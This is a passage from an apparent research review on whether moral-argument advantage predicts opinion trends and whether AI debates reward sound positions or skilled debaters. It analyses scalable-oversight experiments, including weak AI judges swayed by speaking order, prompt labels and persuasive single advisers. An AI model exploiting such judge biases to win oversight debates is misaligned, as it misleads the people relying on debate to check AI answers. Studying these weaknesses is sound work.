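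People on opposite sides of the question agreed less. Their coefficient was 0.82 in the United States, where perfect agreement would have produced about 0.85 after sampling error, and 0.53 in Brazil, where it would have produced 0.72. Vartanova and colleagues also acknowledge that their list may have prompted arguments people would not have thought of on their own. A tick records only that an argument applies, not how good it is or how many words a debater would need to make it convincing.

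### What the polls showed

The 2019 study compared these scores with answers to the General Social Survey, in which Americans have answered many of the same questions since 1972. The position more popular with liberals had the argument advantage on 64 of 74 moral issues, and opinion moved in the liberal direction on 58. The two sets of issues may not fully overlap, but the counts imply that the position with the advantage gained ground on at least 48 issues. Differences in argument advantage accounted for about half of the variation in how opinion changed.

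The theory also offers a reason why public opinion changes quickly on some issues and hardly at all on others. Souza cites polls in which 62% of Americans opposed legal recognition of same-sex marriage in 2000 and 60% supported it in 2015. Over the same years, the share who considered abortion morally acceptable stayed at around 45%. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling explains that the case for same-sex marriage rests on fairness and the case against it on authority and purity. He says both sides have powerful arguments on euthanasia and banning pornography. Abortion is similar to these issues, since one side can appeal to harm to women and the other to harm to the fetus.

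*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) used polls up to 2010 to predict opinion on 63 issues in 2018, a harder test than explaining past trends. Assuming no change gave a typical error of 6.7 percentage points. Extending each issue's own past trend reduced this to 5.3, and using argument advantage reduced it to 4.5. When the predictions started from 2016 instead, argument advantage did no better than past trends. The test also fell short of a true forecast, because participants rated the arguments well after 2010 and might already have absorbed the winning side's case.

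If arguments cause the change, liberals who argue more should have moved further. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, tested this prediction with two American surveys. Among liberals, discussing politics one standard deviation more often was associated with 13% higher odds of holding the position with the argument advantage. The association was stronger on issues where the advantage was larger. Among conservatives, it was close to zero in one survey and slightly negative in the other. This pattern is hard to explain if political talk makes everyone more liberal, or if it pushes each group towards its own stereotype. But liberals who often discuss politics may differ from other liberals in ways the researchers did not measure.

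### Tests outside the United States

According to Souza, a British test on 108 questions found the same pattern as the American one. In Brazil, Souza had to combine two sets of polls to find 24 usable issues. For example, the share of Brazilians who wanted smoking cannabis to remain a crime fell from 83% in 1995 to 67% in 2017, a drop of about 30% per decade in the odds of holding that view. Across all 24 issues, argument advantage explained 21% of the variation in opinion change, less than half as much as in the 2019 study. Neither set of polls gave a reliable result on its own.

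The largest test, by Strimling and colleagues in 2025, covered 33 issues in 94 societies. Participants in the United States and Greece rated the arguments, and their ratings agreed almost perfectly. The table compares the results with those of other tests, including *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (2023), which studied support for 35 policies. A correlation of 1 would mean that argument advantage perfectly predicted the direction and relative speed of change.

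| Test | Issues | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souza, Brazil | 24 | 0.46 | 0.07 to 0.73 |
| Eriksson and colleagues, United States | 27 | 0.61 | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* | 35 | 0.79 | 0.62 to 0.89 |
| Strimling and colleagues, 94 societies | 33 | 0.63 | 0.36 to 0.83 |

These four confirmations are not independent, because Strimling co-wrote the global and American discussion studies and co-supervised Souza's dissertation. The work also uses the same method of scoring arguments throughout.

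Some predictions in the global study also clearly failed. Giving immigrants the same rights as citizens had an argument advantage of 0.47, one of the highest, but the odds of supporting it fell by about 21% per decade. Strimling and colleagues single this out as a failed prediction, but their full results contain others. The view that parents can be justified in beating their children had an advantage of −0.28, yet it became more common across the 35 countries with data. Acceptance of soft drugs grew almost as fast as acceptance of homosexuality, though its argument advantage was less than half as large (0.23 against 0.57).

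### Other explanations

A change in overall support can mean that people changed their minds or that younger people replaced older ones. Researchers can largely separate the two by comparing people born in the same years from one poll to the next, but the trends in these tests mix them. Souza describes the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's theory that people who grow up in economic security take survival for granted and care more about self-expression. As they replace older generations, acceptance of divorce and homosexuality should rise even if arguments persuade no one. Argument advantage would still predict the trends, because the positions that secure generations prefer are often the ones supported by liberty and fairness arguments.

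Personal contact could also change moral views. Someone who learns that a close friend is gay may drop an objection to same-sex marriage without hearing any argument for it. Contact is a less promising explanation for changing views on cannabis or protest marches, whereas the argument theory applies one measure to all of these issues.

Political leaders and courts may also move opinion. The 2022 forecasting paper leaves them out, arguing that single events have temporary effects while arguments influence opinion constantly. That is plausible for one court ruling but less plausible for a party that campaigns against immigration for twenty years.

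Moral arguments may come after changes in behaviour. *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress* observes that people defend their conduct with arguments much like those earlier generations already knew, which suggests that they use the arguments to justify what they do. Strimling and colleagues mention a possible case in nineteenth-century Stockholm, where historians have attributed the spread of unmarried cohabitation to the rising cost of weddings. If a practice spreads first and its defenders then find fairness arguments for it, a survey taken afterwards will record an argument advantage that did not exist at the start. Nobody has directly tested whether argument advantage scores are stable over time.

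Experiments can test whether arguments have the effects that the model assumes. Earlier experiments gave mixed results, but Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, found support for the assumption. They gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. Arguments about care and fairness could persuade both liberals and conservatives, while arguments from loyalty, authority and purity mostly persuaded conservatives. Strimling calls this result a "built-in moral tilt" (Institute for Futures Studies, *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*). Arguments therefore probably contribute to the trends, but we can't tell from the polls how much.

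### From public argument to a single debate

If the same arguments move liberal and conservative judges differently, a position's advantage in AI debate will depend on who is judging, and at least one of the two panels must have an ease gap. The experiment can't show which one, because that depends on whether loyalty, authority and purity are real grounds for a moral conclusion. If they are, liberal judges may be ignoring good reasons. If they aren't, conservative judges may be giving weight to bad ones.

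The polling trends are much weaker evidence of the size of that gap. In the example with 1,000 liberals, only 40 changed their minds in a round, 25 in one direction and 15 in the other. This small imbalance matters because it recurs over thousands of conversations. A debate judge hears one exchange and has to choose a side, so even a strong trend over forty years is compatible with a modest advantage in any one debate.

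Unlike a debate, public argument also builds on its own results. Conservatives in the model move towards the favoured position because they meet more and more of its supporters. A debate gives both sides equal time however popular they are. A panel of the model's conservatives would therefore give neither position an advantage, while a panel of its liberals would favour one from the start.

Time also affects which arguments can succeed. The public can spend years discussing a single premise, and people who reject a long argument at first may accept its parts one by one. Strimling told Nautilus that opinion moves only if people use effective arguments and keep discussing the question. A debater limited to 200 words can't persuade people gradually in this way.

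In the charity debate, the two kinds of advantage might favour opposite sides. Both debaters can appeal to harm, because children will die either way. The debater for the vaccination programme can also appeal to fairness, since the children it would save have done nothing to deserve less help than Hanna. Hanna's debater can appeal to loyalty between neighbours, which moves fewer people. If survey participants ticked the arguments in this way, the programme would have the argument advantage and the theory would predict that opinion drifts towards it over the years, though Hanna's debater could still win most of the 200-word debates.

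## Do AI debates on moral questions favour the position or the better debater?

If Hanna's debater keeps winning, the reason could be the position it argues or its skill. Carro and colleagues ran the closest available test of which matters more. Four AI models debated 145 moral and opinion questions in front of an AI judge, and swapped sides. On average, the stronger debater in a pair won about 64% of the verdicts, while the more successful position on each question won 84.5%, so the position mattered more. But many of the questions had fairly obvious answers, so the result doesn't show how much of the position's advantage came from being easier to argue.

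### How the experiment worked

The researchers started with 300 questions. Two hundred came from MoralChoice, a dataset that includes both high- and low-ambiguity dilemmas. Another 50 were moral and causal stories from cognitive science papers, and 50 were contentious opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

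Before any debate, each model answered every question five times and then answered a reworded version. If rewording changed any model's answer, the researchers dropped the question. This removed more than half of the 300 questions, and the most finely balanced ones were probably the most likely to be dropped.

Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then read the transcript, explained its reasoning and chose the position it considered right. In simultaneous debates, the two debaters wrote each round without seeing the other's text for that round. All six possible pairs of debaters argued each question twice, swapping sides, and the judge read every debate twice, with the order of the arguments reversed the second time. This produced 24 verdicts per question.

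In sequential debates, which produced 12 verdicts per question, the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying. The researchers also ran eight consultancy sessions per question, with each of the four models advising once for each position. In these sessions, the judge could question the single adviser.

### What 84.5% agreement means

Carro and colleagues report how often the judge chose the same position on the same question. They give no formula, but they treat 50% as the lowest possible score, so the figure must be the share of verdicts that went to whichever position won more often. Even a judge who flipped coins would score above 50% on this measure, because 24 flips rarely split exactly 12 to 12. For an even number of flips n, the expected share for the more frequent side is:

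1/2 + C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

Here C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the n flips. The table compares the reported agreement with this baseline.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Reported agreement | Expected from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |

The 24 verdicts in the simultaneous format are not fully independent, because they come from only 12 debates. If the judge always reached the same verdict on both readings of a debate, the baseline would rise from 58% to 61%. Agreement of 84.5%, or about 20 of the 24 verdicts, is still far higher.

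Coin flips are a less useful comparison for consultancy, because a judge who always followed the advice would choose each position four times and score exactly 50%. The favoured position received an average of 6.2 verdicts out of eight. At most four of those came from sessions in which the adviser argued for it. In the four sessions where the adviser, a stronger model than the judge, argued against it unopposed, the judge must therefore have rejected the advice at least 2.2 times on average, or 55% of the time.

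### Comparing the two effects

To compare position with skill, let p be how often the stronger debater wins when defending the favoured position, and q how often it wins when defending the other one. It defends each position equally often, so its overall win rate w and the agreement rate a are:

w = (p + q)/2 and a = (p + 1 − q)/2

The stronger debater's win rates in the six pairings were 80%, 69%, 63%, 61%, 56% and 56%, which average about 64%. With the favoured position's overall win rate (a) at 84.5%, the stronger debater's win rate comes to about 99% when arguing the favoured position (p) and about 30% when arguing the other one (q). Switching from the favoured position to the other one therefore lowered the stronger debater's win rate by 69 percentage points. Giving the favoured position to the weaker debater lowered that position's win rate by only 28 points, from 99% to about 70%.

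The 69-point figure is somewhat too high, because it counts whichever position won more often as "favoured". Even if coin flips decided the debates, this method would produce a gap of about 16 points. The 28-point figure depends on which models took part, and debaters with a wider range of skill would make skill look more important. Still, the difference between the two effects is large.

These numbers also explain how o3 could win about 70% of its verdicts even though the position mattered so much. It would reach 70% by winning every time it defended the favoured position and 40% of the time when it defended the other. Because the debaters swap sides, none can get far above 50% without winning some debates from the unfavoured side.

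Another number in the paper seems to be a more direct measure. For their significance tests, Carro and colleagues removed ties and kept 185 decisive trials. Six pairings on 145 questions make 870 combinations, so the other 685 were presumably ties, in which neither debater won more often than its opponent after they swapped sides. A tie usually means that the same position won whoever argued it, but it can also mean that the verdict followed the order in which the judge read the arguments.

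The win rates rule out a count of only 185 combinations in which one debater came out ahead. If ties count as half a win for each debater, the rates require at least about 240. If ties are left out, 185 is still too few, because a 56% win rate would not be statistically significant even if all 185 came from one pairing, and the paper reports that every pairing was significant. The 185 may include only clean sweeps, in which one debater won all four verdicts. Ties could then make up at most about 73% of the combinations, not 79%. The agreement rate is a safer basis for the conclusion.

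### Arguing for what a debater believes

All four models had higher ratings when they defended the answer they had given before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this to support the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the models might have done better because those positions were easier to argue. If both debaters believe that a teacher should report a cheating student, whoever argues for reporting is always the sincere one. A win for reporting then counts as a win for sincerity, even if sincerity made no difference to the speech.

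The four models probably agreed on most questions, since the researchers could sort the moral scenarios by the norm the models put first, such as "do not deceive" or "do your duty". A cleaner test would hold the position fixed by comparing speeches for reporting the student from two equally skilled models, one that believes in reporting and one that doesn't.

The researchers also asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare arguments that the same debater had made for and against its own belief. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest this is because lying takes effort and leads people to tell more elaborate stories, though they doubt the comparison applies to AI.

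A simpler explanation is that a debater defending an unpopular answer has more to explain, so it gives more reasons and examples, as the vaccination programme's debater has to do against Hanna's. If so, the judge often chose a position even though the case against it was better written. But GPT-5-chat rated single arguments outside the debate, and Claude 3.5 Haiku might have rated them differently.

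### Prior belief, ease of argument or an obvious answer

Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced its verdicts. The consultancy results fit this explanation, since the judge often rejected the only side it had heard. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a similar problem on questions with known answers. However, Carro and colleagues measured only the debaters' beliefs and did not ask the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for its views before the debates.

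The favoured positions may also have been easier to argue in 600 words. A judge with no firm opinion could then have kept reaching the same verdict because one side always had the simpler case. The experiment neither confirms nor rules out this explanation, which is the one that would support the ease-gap thesis.

The favoured positions may have won because they were right. The published examples include a judge deciding whether to take a large bribe, a personal trainer deciding whether to claim qualifications he doesn't have, and a shopper deciding whether to mock someone who can't reach the top shelf. Almost every moral theory gives the same answer to these questions. A debate format in which the argument for the trainer's lie won half the time would be a bad one, so high agreement on such questions is a good sign.

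A mixture of easy and hard questions could produce the whole result. Suppose 70% of the questions were obvious and the judge reached the same verdict on them 23 times out of 24, while verdicts on the other 30% were coin flips. Average agreement would be 84.5%, the reported figure, even though the position had no influence on the hard questions.

Some verdicts on the obvious questions were wrong. No question in the simultaneous format had perfect agreement, so at least one of the 24 verdicts must have endorsed the trainer's lie. Judging by the win rates, the stronger debater was probably defending the unfavoured position in nearly all of these upsets, so skill could sometimes overcome even a very large position advantage.

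Several further measurements would help to separate the three explanations. The table shows what each would lead us to expect.

| Measurement | Judge's prior belief | Ease of argument | Obvious soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the judge before the debate | Verdicts match its earlier answers | Debates often move it towards the easier side | Verdicts match its earlier answers |
| Use a judge with different beliefs | The favoured positions change | Most favoured positions stay the same | The favoured positions stay the same |
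| Separate dilemmas by ambiguity | Agreement is high wherever the judge has a firm view | Agreement is high on some ambiguous dilemmas too | Agreement is high only on low-ambiguity dilemmas |
| Change the word limit | Little changes | Some advantages shrink or grow | Little changes |

The explanations overlap, but separating the dilemmas by ambiguity would be easy because MoralChoice already includes both high- and low-ambiguity ones. If agreement on the high-ambiguity dilemmas fell to about 58%, most of the headline result would come from dilemmas with obvious answers. If it stayed near 85%, either the judge's beliefs or ease of argument would have to explain it, and asking for the judge's answers before the debates would help show which.

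Research on AI moral judgment outside debate suggests that the split would matter. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on 2,939 everyday dilemmas, changing how each story was told but keeping the moral conflict the same. Verdicts were least stable in the ambiguous cases, and the charity's choice between Hanna and the vaccines is much closer to those cases than to the bribe. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after small changes in wording but flipped when the story's point of view changed. A skilled debater also chooses whose point of view to present.

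### The advantage of speaking last

In the sequential debates, the second speaker won more often than expected by chance in every pairing except o3 against Gemini. Carro and colleagues attribute this to the format, in which the second speaker can answer the argument the first has just made, and nobody can answer the second speaker's final turn.

However, the way the researchers assigned positions could also explain this. The first speaker chose a side to defend after reading a description of a judge whose character clashed with the speaker's beliefs. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might read that the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. The models often responded by choosing the side they did not believe in, which left the second speaker to defend the side that the first speaker believed.

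The real judge had no such character and was told to be objective. If it shared the debaters' ordinary moral views, the second speaker would often win by having the more believable position. Each debater took a turn at speaking first, which evens out differences between the debaters but not between the positions. The sequential results therefore can't separate the advantage of speaking last from the advantage of defending the more believable position. Simultaneous debates avoid this problem because every debater argued both sides and the judge read the arguments in both orders.

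A study of older models gives better evidence that AI judges favour the last speaker. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to pick the winners of debates that people had written on a public website. They balanced one set of debates so that the side that spoke last had won exactly half, as judged by the website's audience. With the sides labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 chose the supporting side 61% of the time when it spoke last and 33% when the opposing side did. Speaking last added about 0.56 to a side's log-odds of being chosen. GPT-4 also tended to favour the side that spoke last.

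Liu and colleagues also found that trivial details of the prompt affected the verdict. GPT-3.5 favoured whichever side the question listed second, regardless of speaking order. When the researchers labelled the supporting side "1" and the opposing side "-1", it chose the opposing side in most debates, even when the supporting side had spoken last. These models are several generations old, and Liu and colleagues warned that later versions might not share their biases. An experimenter should still test any new judge for such effects before attributing a win to the position.

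Human judges don't consistently favour the side that speaks first or the side that speaks last. The first-speaker advantage in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* was smaller across all 369 debates, but still clear. People chose the true side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. On the debating website, however, the audience preferred the side that spoke last in about 68% of 6,058 debates. Speaking order wasn't assigned at random there, so that side may have had other advantages.

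### When the models decide for themselves

The debates considered so far had assigned positions and a separate judge. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) used neither. They took everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. From 3,272 posts, they chose the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most, so the answers were much less obvious than in the case of the trainer's lie.

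Two AI models read each post and decided who was to blame. They could clear the author, blame the author, blame everyone, blame nobody or ask for more information. If they disagreed, they debated for up to four rounds, in which each read the other's explanation and could change its verdict. The table shows how often each model changed its first verdict when the two answered at the same time.

| Pairing | Changes by the first model | Changes by the second model | Never agreed |
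|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 28.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.6% | 41.2% | 17.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.1% | 33.3% | 11.5% |

These percentages include the many dilemmas on which the models agreed from the start. GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed on 46.4% of the dilemmas, so Gemini changed its verdict in about nine out of ten disagreements. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini.

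GPT-4.1 was also the most lenient of the three, clearing the author in 79% to 85% of its first verdicts. A lenient verdict could therefore win because GPT-4.1 did not change its verdict, whether or not leniency was sound or easy to argue. A judged debate removes this advantage because both debaters have to hold their positions to the end.

Speaking in turn reversed this pattern. When Claude went first and GPT-4.1 second, they agreed within one round nearly 90% of the time, compared with 66% when they answered simultaneously. When GPT-4.1 went first, the figure was only 40%. GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict once it had given one, but it readily adopted Claude's verdict when it read that first.

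Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated the size of this effect with a statistical model that controlled for each AI's usual preferences and the dilemma. One earlier verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of giving that verdict by 9.2. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, so Claude was almost unaffected. In log-odds, the effect on GPT-4.1 was about 2.2, roughly four times the value of speaking last for GPT-3.5 in the older study. The two tasks differ, but order can matter a great deal on contested moral questions.

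When all three models spoke in turn, they reached agreement on virtually every dilemma, but the speaking order influenced which verdict they agreed on. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude third, they cleared the dilemma's author in over 70% of cases, but this tendency disappeared when Claude went second. Near-unanimous agreement is therefore weak evidence that a moral verdict is sound, since a different order might have produced similar agreement on a different verdict.

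The models also changed their verdicts less often when the researchers told them to prioritise convincing their opponent, and the share of debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 that ended in disagreement rose from 9.4% to 18.4%. Gemini responded to the debate setting before it had read anything from an opponent. It cleared the author in about 27% of dilemmas when it answered alone and in about 51% of its opening verdicts in debates. This complicates the proposal to ask a judge for its opinion beforehand. Researchers would have to use instructions close to those of the debate, or they might measure a different opinion from the one the judge holds during the debate.

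The researchers ran each debate only once and used models that newer ones have since replaced. When they repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.2, it kept its first verdict much as GPT-4.1 did, but it did not copy earlier speakers' verdicts. An order effect measured in one model therefore does not reliably predict the effect in another.

### Intuitive against counterintuitive positions

The most direct test of the thesis would have debaters argue for named ethical theories, or for a counterintuitive conclusion against a common-sense one, and then swap sides. A literature search up to October 2026 found no such experiment with a separate judge. The closest studies showed people one side at a time.

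In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots, one that reasoned from deontological rules and one from utilitarian consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, exchanging about 50 messages in total, and answered them again. The researchers used the pattern of answers to score each person's deontological and utilitarian leanings separately.

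The deontological and utilitarian chatbots each strengthened people's leaning toward the view they argued for, by almost the same amount. In both groups, the change accounted for 43% of the relevant variation in scores. Both shifts persisted two weeks later, although the deontological one had faded somewhat. If deontology were much easier to argue than utilitarianism, its chatbot should have moved people further, but it did not in this experiment.

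In a second experiment, with 274 Americans, people who talked to the deontological chatbot had stronger deontological leanings and weaker utilitarian ones than people who used no chatbot. The utilitarian chatbot strengthened utilitarian leanings but left deontological ones unchanged. That difference could favour the deontologist in a zero-sum debate. But Lyu and colleagues didn't let either chatbot answer the other, and a theory that persuades well unopposed might be easy to attack.

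*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond when an AI contradicts their moral judgment. The researchers asked 130 people about the trolley problem and the footbridge version, then showed each person an argument from ChatGPT for the opposite answer. About 32% reversed their judgment on the trolley problem and 37% on the footbridge, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The researchers had expected more reversals on the trolley problem because they thought emotional judgments, like those about the footbridge, would be harder to change.

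In the footbridge case, between 14% and 51% of the people who first opposed pushing the person came to approve of it after reading a counterintuitive argument. At first, 35 people approved and 95 did not, and 48 people in total reversed their judgment. The low figure assumes that all 35 supporters changed sides, and the high figure assumes that none did. Some of the opponents may have changed their answer because the experimenter had just challenged it, and Tamura and colleagues had no group that answered twice without reading an argument to rule this out. Nobody reminded the opponents why pushing someone to his death seemed wrong, as an opposing debater would do first.

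*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a debate system that already allows a direct test, because the experimenter can choose the ethical theory that the adjudicator applies. An experimenter could record one set of footbridge debates, with the debaters swapping sides, and give the same transcripts to a utilitarian adjudicator, a deontological one and one with no assigned theory. If the side defending the push lost by a similar margin before all three, the adjudicator's moral theory could not be the main reason. If it lost only before the deontologist and the adjudicator with no assigned theory, the adjudicator's prior moral views probably affected the result more than the debaters' 600 words did.

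## When the answer is known, does the true side win?

When a question has a known answer, experimenters can tell whether the correct side won, which they can't do in a footbridge debate. If a false answer wins most of its debates, something other than correctness must be helping it. Human judges usually favor the true side more after a debate than before it, but its final lead ranges from overwhelming to barely detectable. The lead is largest when judges can check the debaters' claims.

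### Debaters who can see what the judge cannot

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave AI debaters a long science-fiction story and a comprehension question with two possible answers. The judge saw the question and the debate but not the story. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked every quotation that matched the text, so the judge knew which were genuine. Each debate ran for three rounds with 150 words per speech.

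People who answered without help were right 60% of the time, and those who judged debates were right 88% of the time. For AI judges, the figures were 48% and 76%. With a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, people were right 78% of the time and AI judges only 54%.

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. As the debaters improved, the true side's advantage grew. But with a single adviser instead of a debate, more persuasive advisers made AI judges less accurate. These results are good evidence that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. They also count against the ease-gap thesis, because they suggest that a false answer that is easy to argue will win less often as its opponents get better.

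However, the choice of questions favoured the truth. Khan and colleagues kept only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had picked the correct answer and called it unambiguous. The judges lacked information that a quotation could supply. The researchers noticed that "some answers are easier to defend than others", but they were comparing debaters, so they had the debaters swap sides and averaged the results to cancel out the difference.

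Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI judges on a wider range of tasks. In some of these, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Debate beat an adviser assigned a side at random on every task. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate helped consistently only on the tasks with a hidden text, and results on the others were mixed.

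### People judging unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested 507 people without giving the debaters a hidden text. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For each, they wrote one true and one false general belief, then ten pairs of specific statements that fitted those beliefs.

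One topic was supersonic aircraft, where the false general belief is that nobody has built a reliable one. For a specific question about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. The false statement was that the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest when the idea proved unviable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the point in three rounds of up to 100 words each. One cited Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied that a government cannot ban something that does not really exist. The researchers had told participants not to look anything up, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde could rely only on what the debaters said about it.

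Participants first reported which general belief they held, and the researchers kept the two groups roughly equal in size. Participants then chose between the specific statements before and after either reading one debate or questioning a single adviser. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after | Switched to the truth | Switched away from it |
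|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 | 2 |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 | 2 |
| Single adviser, all judges | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The improvement under debate is statistically reliable, but the final accuracy is unimpressive, at 53 right answers out of 92. Coin flips would land at least that far from half about one time in six. The debate group also had more room to improve, since most of its members initially chose the false statement. The single adviser changed a larger share of answers than debate did, but about as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right, as one would expect from an adviser who defends the wrong answer half the time. Participants' average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale after hearing the adviser, compared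 with a rise from 58 to 68 after a debate.

Judges who held the false general belief are the closest match in the study to judges facing a counterintuitive moral position. After the debate, they still chose the false statement more often than the true one. Among people who started with the false specific statement, debate corrected 13 of the 36 (36%) who held the false general belief and 6 of the 18 (33%) who held the true one. These rates are almost the same, so most of the remaining gap between the groups reflects where they began. The numbers are small, and neither group's improvement was significant on its own after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

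The true side finished with a log-odds advantage of 0.86 among judges with the true general belief and −0.22 among those without it. The facts about supersonic aircraft are the same for both panels, so the difference of about 1.1 comes from the ease gap. This is slightly larger than the order effect of 0.93 in the human-judged detective debates.

A better analogue would be accuracy on questions whose true answers strike most people as wrong. The topic of black holes comes close. The false belief is that nobody can photograph one, because an object from which no light escapes would look completely black. A debater can say this in one sentence and sound decisive, while the opponent has to explain that the picture shows glowing gas around the black hole, with a dark region in the middle. Comparing accuracy on such topics with accuracy on topics where the truth is the obvious answer would show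 how much awkwardness hurts a true position. But 92 judges spread over ten topics would leave only about nine per topic, too few to measure this.

The researchers also tested whether groups judge better than individuals. After collecting the data, they sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three whose members had read the same debate. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after. When votes were weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy was 45.8% before the debates and 65.3% after, the highest final figure for human judges in the study. Weighting can help because confident judges were more often right. Of those who rated their confidence at 75 or above after a debate, 74% had chosen the true statement.

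But most of the groups' gain came from the debates. Individuals in the debate and group-discussion conditions were already right about 61% of the time, and pooling their votes added between one and four points. Voting also did little to correct shared mistakes. Groups in which most members held the false general belief improved from 19.4% to 44.4% under weighted voting, almost exactly what individuals with that belief achieved alone. Some participants discussed the debate in a chat room before answering again. Their accuracy stayed at about 62%, while their confidence kept rising.

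### AI judges on the same questions

The AI judges had a different problem, because they already knew many of the answers. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after a debate for judges with no assigned belief.

| AI judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
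| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 | 58.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically reliable. Gemma's result still matters, because it would have done much better by ignoring the debates.

Speaking order explains part of the result. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when it read the true side first and 42.4% when it read the true side second. Gemma was right 67.7% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. In the log-odds model, coming first had an effect of about 0.86 on Gemma's choice of a side, while being true had an effect of −0.12. An experimenter who used only one order would have concluded that debate leads Gemma toward the truth or away from it, depending on the order. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no reliable order effect, even when the researchers gave it a belief to hold.

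The researchers instructed AI judges to hold the false general belief so that they would start with the wrong answer. After the debates, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, but GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These numbers are hard to interpret because the instructions told each judge both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the debate gave it strong reasons. A model that keeps its answer may be giving more weight to the first instruction, so the human results are better evidence about prior belief.

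The ten-topic study also put several AI judges with opposing beliefs on one panel and had them discuss each debate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who held the true belief abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while minority judges who held the false belief switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The researchers suggest that incorrect positions may have been more persuasive, which would count against the idea that lies are hard to defend.

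The evidence that the false statements were easier to argue is weak. The difference was not significant after correction, and the researchers offer another explanation, that the models held more firmly to the false beliefs they had been assigned. The pattern reversed when the panels combined different models with different personas. In panels of three, judges with the true belief gave way 18.7% of the time and those with the false belief 25.8%. If the false statements were inherently easier to argue, changing the panel's membership should not have reversed the result.

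None of the voting methods significantly improved the AI groups' accuracy. With weighted voting, for example, the accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 52.5% to 55.3%. Requiring the copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% after the debates to 44.0% after the discussion.

### Strong beliefs and trusted answers

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used claims about COVID-19 because people have strong beliefs about the pandemic, whereas most have no strong views on supersonic aviation. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical, could question two GPT-4o debaters who cited reference sources. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, from 64.2% to 71.1% among mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. The 15-point benefit for mainstream judges mentioned earlier is debate's lead over a single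 adviser. Mainstream judges did unusually badly with the adviser, with accuracy falling from 63.4% to 56.0%, while sceptics' accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3%.

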